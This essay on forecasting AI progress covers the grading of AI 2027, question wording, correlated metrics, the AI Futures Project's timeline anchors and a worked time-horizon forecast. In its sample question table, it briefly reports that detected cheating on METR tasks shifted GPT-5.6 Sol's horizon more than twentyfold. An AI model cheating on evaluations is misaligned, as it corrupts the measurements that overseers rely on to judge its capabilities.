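*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, made dated predictions about many metrics. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), also by the AI Futures Project, found that overall, the metrics had moved about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

That grade depends on how the predictions are weighted. The project averaged its categories, such as compute and revenue. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, because seven of them concern compute, which mostly kept pace with the scenario. Two years of the scenario take 37 months at a pace of 0.65 and 29 months at 0.84.

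The individual results vary widely. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon progressed at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the project's timelines model, but at 0.66 times the pace in the graph the project originally published, which contained an error. The project graded its own forecasts, though it published its data and the overall grade isn't flattering.

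The project's expected dates moved later during 2025 and have since moved earlier. In the three months before the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. (An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.) Part of this change came from a change in measurement, because METR had switched to a new task suite. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

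### When the target doesn't follow the metric

*AI 2027* also had a metric that kept pace while the target fell behind. Time horizons grew about as fast as the model projected, but the project graded AI's effect on the speed of AI research as behind schedule, mainly because it had overestimated that effect at the start. Its revised figure for the end of 2025 was close to its original figure for the start of the scenario.

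Participants in the 2025 survey made errors in both directions. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. They were right that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat, but wrong to think that models wouldn't give much help to people with basic training. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

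One participant, reviewing their own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, found that they had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Forecasters often assume the opposite, that benchmarks will improve quickly while practical value lags. Even someone who knew the 2025 benchmark scores in advance would have had to guess how much customers would pay, how OpenAI would rate its models and what the public would worry about.

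### When the wording decides the answer

Two people can agree about AI and still give different dates because they read a question differently. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH, when the record without such tools was about 70%. Steinhardt's forecasts excluded these tools because many competition problems become easy if a computer can try a thousand options. A commenter pointed out that the text of the Metaculus question didn't seem to exclude them.

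Metaculus's question about the first "weakly general" AI system has a larger problem of this kind. The median date has moved later even as benchmark scores have risen, which might look like growing doubt about AI. But the question doesn't ask about benchmarks in general. It requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a text-based Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Silver Prize
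- score at least 90% on a robust test of working out what pronouns refer to, such as WinoGrande
- reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play

The system must also be able to explain its answers and report on its progress in the game.

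Better scores on most tests do little to bring this date forward. Ho and colleagues expect that o1 and o3 would already do very well on WinoGrande, and SAT maths is far easier than the problems models now solve. But developers train on much of the public web, which probably contains more than ten SAT exams, so a strict reader could disqualify almost every leading model. The Loebner contest no longer runs. Someone would also have to teach a leading model a game from 1984 under the stated limits, which has little commercial value.

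If the remaining obstacles are mostly of this kind, the median will drift later without any bad news about AI. For example, if forecasters always give a 25% chance that someone will meet the conditions in the coming year, the median is always about 2.4 years away, so it moves a year later every year.

Forecasts without these conditions offer a rough test, because they shouldn't also have moved later if wording fully explained the drift on Metaculus. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later in 2025, then earlier in 2026. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. The criteria therefore probably explain part of the drift, but some forecasters may also have had real doubts.

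The Institute's own question about artificial general intelligence is much more demanding than Metaculus's. It asks when most of the panel will agree that a commercially available system can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A model could meet all of Metaculus's conditions and still be far from this standard, so a gap of decades between the two medians needn't reflect any disagreement about the pace of progress.

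People can also misread the Institute's median date of 2050. It applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. An overall probability of 50% therefore requires a conditional probability of 62.5% (50% / 80%). The experts' conditional probability was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their unconditional median is nearer 2057.

People who write forecasting questions can misinterpret the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the LEAP panel, after a reader noticed an error about a question that asked panelists to predict other people's judgments. If everyone expects 30% of the panel to call future progress rapid, that doesn't mean there is a 30% chance that progress will be rapid.

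### How much a short record can settle

Most of these forecasts covered only a year or so, which limits the error from even a bad growth rate. If a metric doubles every four months, a forecast that assumes seven will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and about 86 after five. A forecaster whose one-year predictions look acceptable may therefore be using a growth rate that would give very inaccurate predictions over a decade.

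The record also contains fewer independent results than it seems to. Hypermind, Metaculus and the 2022 tournament all asked about MATH and MMLU, so several sets of forecasts were wrong because of one model, Minerva. The five benchmark scores in the 2025 survey tend to rise together, so they aren't five separate tests of a forecaster either.

Some published track records add little evidence because they lack probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. Whether that 48% hit rate is excellent or poor depends on whether the predictions were long shots or near-certainties. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. Of the essay's eight major predictions, it rates three as on track, one as wrong, and four as still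 open or too early to judge.

Short-run accuracy also does not show whose long-run forecasts to trust. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later (p = 0.39). In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

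The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, and both groups had to predict Bostrom's standards as well as the technology.

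## How should a forecaster choose and combine metrics?

Several of the failed forecasts had weaknesses that forecasters could have found before drawing a trend line. One used a revenue figure that was months out of date, and a question about general AI depended on a 1984 Atari game. A forecaster can check for such problems in a fixed order, starting with the target.

### From a decision to a set of metrics

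A forecast is more useful when its target is something that somebody needs to know for a decision. Sempere complains in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that most forecasting questions about AI aren't connected to one. For example, a tournament asked how many papers on language processing would appear online by 2030. A forecast of how many bookkeepers local firms will hire in 2030 would be more useful to a college deciding whether to expand its bookkeeping course.

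The next step is to write down everything that has to happen between a test score and that target:

1. AI systems do routine bookkeeping correctly on clean test records.
2. They also do it on a real firm's records, with receipts missing.
3. They cost less than a bookkeeper, including the time someone spends checking their work.
4. Firms adopt them.
5. Those firms hire fewer bookkeepers.

If each step has an 80% chance of happening by 2030, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen by then is only 33%. Each step needs its own metric. Benchmark scores cover the first, and a trial on last year's accounts could cover the second. The other three need, in order, the cost of each correctly closed month, an adoption survey weighted by employment, and counts of job advertisements. Where no metric exists, the forecaster has to guess and should write the guess down,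 because leaving the step out amounts to assuming that it happens immediately.

The forecaster should then check that each metric's scale supports the claim. A forecast that something will double, for example, needs a scale with a true zero. The metric also needs room to measure further progress. METR's suite of early 2026 became unreliable above 16 hours, so once a model reached a 12-hour horizon, the suite could reliably measure less than half a doubling more. Second Thoughts points out that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of much later models, because tests hard enough for them don't exist yet. The forecaster should also ask whether developers gain from a higher score and can train on similar tasks, in which case Goodhart's law applies. Costa adds that the forecaster should check whether enough systems have results on both of the metrics that a link connects.

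A forecaster should state in advance what would count against the forecast. A metric that doubles every four months grows 8-fold in a year, while one that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold. Someone who expects the faster rate could promise to switch to the slower one if growth after a year is less than fivefold, about halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. With a metric as noisy as METR's time horizon, one model's result might not be enough to show which rate is right, but after two years the rates give 64-fold and 11-fold growth, which are much easier to tell apart.

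Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* applies this to another organisation's forecast. It makes Anthropic's definition of "powerful AI" precise enough that the prediction could turn out false, then describes the progress that would have to happen before 2027 for it to come true. It says it would have been better if Anthropic had made such intermediate predictions itself.

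### Metrics for four targets

Next year's score on a benchmark is the easiest thing to forecast, because the metric is also the target. The forecaster can extend the trend in logits, using results from one version of the benchmark and one harness, and then allow for faulty tasks. Suppose the best score is 70% and rises by 1.2 logits a year. Extending that trend gives 89% next year. If 5% of the tasks are impossible, the best model solves 74% of the sound ones, and applying the same gain to those tasks lowers the forecast to 86%.

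For the automation of AI research, the most direct metric is the share of real research tasks that agents finish without help, broken down by type of work. Uplift comes next, because it covers people and AI working together. Benchmarks and time horizons are less direct but have longer records. None of these metrics shows whether finishing tasks faster will speed up overall progress, since something else may become the bottleneck. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times during the study, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

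To forecast effects on jobs, a forecaster needs figures on hours, pay and vacancies in particular occupations, along with adoption and cost. The share of labour that AI has automated is hard to measure, although it sounds more direct. Sempere notes that automation often replaces a service with a different one. Portable music players didn't automate concert halls, and a restaurant designed for robots may serve a different menu. Employment figures would reflect jobs lost this way, which a count of automated tasks would miss.

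To forecast a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, forecasters need tests of that specific capability, run with the best available tools. Average success rates can be misleading here because an attacker may need to succeed only once. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts. Real attackers may get fewer attempts, since failures can alert the defenders, but a forecaster relying on a 50% or 80% time horizon could still notice the danger too late. Forecasting harm itself is also difficult, because a reasonable forecast of a high probability may lead a company to add safeguards that prevent the harm. Forecasting the test result instead avoids most of this problem, because safeguards on the released model needn't change what the underlying model can do.

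### Writing a question that will resolve

Even terms that sound technical can be ambiguous. Sempere points out that a FLOP may be a 64-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit operation, and that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third may count as one operation or two. Dollar figures can be unclear too. If a chip maker invests $1 billion in a start-up that spends the money on the chip maker's products, it's hard to say what the chips cost. Sempere's group defined a "leading lab" as one that had, within the last two years, done a training run using at least a hundredth of the compute of the largest run up to then. New companies can qualify under that definition, but applying it requires compute figures that developers have mostly stopped publishing.

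Here is how a question about time horizons might deal with the main ambiguities:

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will METR publish an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours for any AI model by 31 December 2028? |
| Version | The task suite METR is using on the day the question opens |
| Harness and budget | Whatever METR uses for its main estimate; results from developers don't count |
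| Reporter | METR's website; the first published central estimate counts, even if METR revises it later |
| Lower bounds | If METR writes only "at least X hours", X counts as the estimate |
| Cheating | Attempts with detected cheating count as failures |
| Models | Unreleased models count if METR names them and publishes an estimate |
| Fallback | If METR retires the suite, results on its successor count after conversion, using at least ten models tested on both; otherwise three judges named in advance decide |

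The rule on cheating can decide the answer by itself, since it changed GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon by a factor of more than 20.

The fallback matters because testers tend to retire a test when models become too good for it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that models reach 40 hours by the deadline, and that in half of those cases METR retires the suite first. If retiring the suite voids the question, then out of every 100 cases, 20 are void, 20 resolve as yes and 60 resolve as no. Forecasters who want to be accurate on questions that resolve should therefore answer 25%, which readers will probably mistake for the chance of the event itself, 40%.

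Some targets are too vague for any single question to capture. For these, Sempere recommends an approach from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, which asks several overlapping questions and combines the answers into an index. The result then depends less on one odd condition, but the approach costs more, and forecasters can find it dull to answer many similar questions.

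Costa proposes a list of what every dated forecast should report. It includes the target, the version, the set-up, the data behind each link, how far the sources depend on each other, and a plan, fixed in advance, for testing the method on past data.

### How much evidence do twenty metrics hold?

Adding metrics helps less than it seems to when their errors have a common cause. Suppose that *n* metrics estimate the same quantity, that each has an error variance of σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum includes *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, so

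variance of the average = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

The average of *k* independent metrics has a variance of σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent metrics that would be just as accurate:

*k* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

For 20 metrics with a correlation of 0.3, *k* is 20 / 6.7, or about 3. With 40 metrics, *k* would be 3.1, and it can't exceed 1 / 0.3, or 3.3, however many are added. If each metric typically misses a date by six months, the average of 20 independent metrics would typically miss by 1.3 months, but the average of these 20 would miss by 3.5.

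The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and it has to be the correlation between errors, not scores. Two good thermometers agree because they measure the same temperature, which doesn't make either less useful. A forecaster can estimate how errors correlate by checking whether past forecasts based on different metrics missed in the same direction, but few series are long enough for a good estimate.

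Costa measured a simpler kind of dependence by counting where the data came from. Of the audit's 71 quantitative records, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon work. The squared shares of the 16 sources add up to 0.542, so the records were as concentrated as if they had come from 1.85 sources of equal size (1 / 0.542). Even the 52 records may overstate the evidence, because they consist of 50% and 80% horizons for 26 systems, and METR derives both of a system's horizons from the same fitted curve.

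The hand-picked sample may overstate the concentration. Costa doesn't blame METR, whose openness about its own errors made much of the audit possible. Forecasters should choose metrics that would go wrong for different reasons, such as a benchmark from one organisation, prices from another and a field trial from a third. Five metrics whose errors have a correlation of 0.05 provide as much information as 4.2 independent ones, which is more than the 20 metrics above provide.

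### Ways of combining metrics

A single index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, suits forecasts of general progress. But strong results on tests that developers train for can raise the index even when results are weak on the tasks a forecaster cares about.

A panel keeps the indicators separate. Costa prefers this because compute, test scores, human preferences and field results have different roles and shouldn't be averaged into one "AGI score". But a forecaster can usually find an indicator that supports what they already believed. They can limit this by deciding in advance which indicators would have to move, and by how much, for them to change the forecast.

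Forecasters can also build separate models and give each one a weight. They should average the models' probabilities rather than their dates. Suppose that one model puts an event in about 2028 and another in about 2036. The average date, 2032, might be one that neither model considers likely. If the first model gives an 80% chance by the end of 2028, the second gives 10%, and the forecaster trusts them 60% and 40%, the combined probability is

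0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52%

The weights are usually a matter of judgment, since few models have a long enough record to earn them.

A forecaster can also combine evidence using milestones, by writing a scenario with dated events and later comparing it with what has happened. The AI Futures Project graded its scenario *AI 2027* this way, and in July 2026 raised its estimate of actual progress from 65% to about 75% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the scenario's automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

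An average pace can combine different results. Second Thoughts points out that, by the project's own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that point, while leading companies' revenue was at 80%. The overall figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Someone forecasting the automation of AI research should give more weight to the 17%, although the project partly attributes the low figure to having overestimated uplift at the start.

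### The AI Futures Project's three anchors

The AI Futures Project's main forecast uses the weighted method to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. The estimate is based on three metrics, which the project calls anchors: time horizon, coding uplift and revenue.

The AI Futures Project began with time horizons, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that this approach has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project reports that in spring 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or six to seven months at the project's estimated doubling time.

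Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling will come faster than the last. In an earlier version of the model, changing this assumption alone could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to about 2050. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's spring update assumed a constant doubling time of 125 days. On that trend, the 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029, months after Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder, so his date relied heavily on the trend speeding up.

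Coding uplift is now the project's preferred anchor. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the project extrapolates the amount above 1:

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians in August were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. With these values, the automated coder arrives in 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, which puts it in May 2028. If an automated coder needs an uplift of 32, as the project's full model implies, the date moves about three and a half months later. But if developers are now 1.2 times as fast, which was the upper end of METR's trial results, the date moves a year later.

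The estimates of current uplift and its growth are therefore the weak points. In Anthropic's staff surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The amount above 1 grew 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The project lengthened this doubling time to three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months. If staff inflated every answer by the same proportion, the doubling time wouldn't change, but growing enthusiasm may lead them to exaggerate more as the tools improve.

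For the revenue anchor, the project assumes that a leading company's annualised revenue will keep growing tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then guesses what revenue a company with an automated coder would have. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company reserves for customers.

The three forecasters gave these dates for an automated coder in August:

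| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their medians differ by more than two years, although they used the same model and mostly the same data. Halstead and Lifland also adjusted the model's output for problems it might not account for. For example, the model gave a 70% chance by January 2030, which Halstead lowered to 60%.

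Kokotajlo's three anchors gave almost the same date, but this agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. He chose all the parameters, and all three anchors use the same model of how fast capability grows. He guessed the parameters without calculating the results first, was struck that the dates agreed "independently", and became slightly more confident. However, the project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters.

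These forecasts changed sharply within three months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their largest single reason was METR's study of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

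They estimated the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much uplift each point of the capabilities index adds | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
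| Trend in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

Most of these dates are close together, but several of the methods depend on data from Anthropic, and METR's study influenced more than one of them. The February date also assumes that the 1.7-fold speed-up is real. Suppose a forecaster had believed the model's 4%, and thought that METR would report such a speed-up 60% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. After the report, the forecaster should think there is a 20% chance that it was real. The forecaster could also conclude that the model's 4% was too low, which is closer to how the project responded. Either way, a reported result that the model had given only a 4% chance is a reason to trust the model less, including its new dates.

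Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that small changes in acceleration can move the dates a lot. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the people raising the most urgent alarms belong to a small circle. If ten forecasters change their dates after reading the same report, their agreement counts as little more than one piece of evidence.

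The project's dates are also conditional on no slowdown. If someone gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 42%.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will complete real research tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, with an 80% success rate. In May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about three hours. Going from three hours to 40 takes

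log₂(40 / 3) = 3.7 doublings

At four months per doubling, that is 15 months, or August 2027. At seven months it is 26 months, or July 2028.

This assumes that real research is no harder than METR's tasks. If AI's horizon on real work is 33 times shorter, as Naam calculates from OpenAI's data, the forecast needs another log₂ 33 = 5 doublings. They would take 20 months at the faster rate and 35 at the slower one. The table also includes a fourfold gap, in case much of the difference comes from whose working time each side measures:

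| Gap between tests and real work | Doublings | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 15 months | 26 months |
| 4-fold | 5.7 | 23 months | 40 months |
| 33-fold | 8.8 | 35 months | 61 months |

The forecaster can turn the table into probabilities by weighting each rate and each gap. Suppose they put 70% on the four-month rate, and 20%, 50% and 30% on the three gaps. By May 2028, 24 months after the start, only the first two cases in the four-month column have happened, with a combined probability of 49%. By May 2029 the probability is 76%. This calculation assumes the rate and the gap are independent, which may be wrong if the training that makes benchmark scores rise quickly also widens the gap.

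The forecaster can also start from real work. Naam puts OpenAI's 80% horizon on it at about 16 minutes in October 2026, 7.2 doublings short of 40 hours. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach 40 hours in March 2029, close to the April 2029 date that the 33-fold gap implies. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because Naam calculated the gap from the same 16 minutes.

How benchmark results relate to real work matters more here than the slope of the benchmark trend. At either rate, a 33-fold gap adds more time than the whole original forecast. Whether the gap stays constant matters even more. If OpenAI's 80% horizon kept doubling every 19 months, the rate from a rough fit to its March and October figures, it would take more than 11 years to reach 40 hours. A forecaster with time for one more measurement should therefore test successive models on the same sample of real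 tasks rather than refine METR's doubling time.
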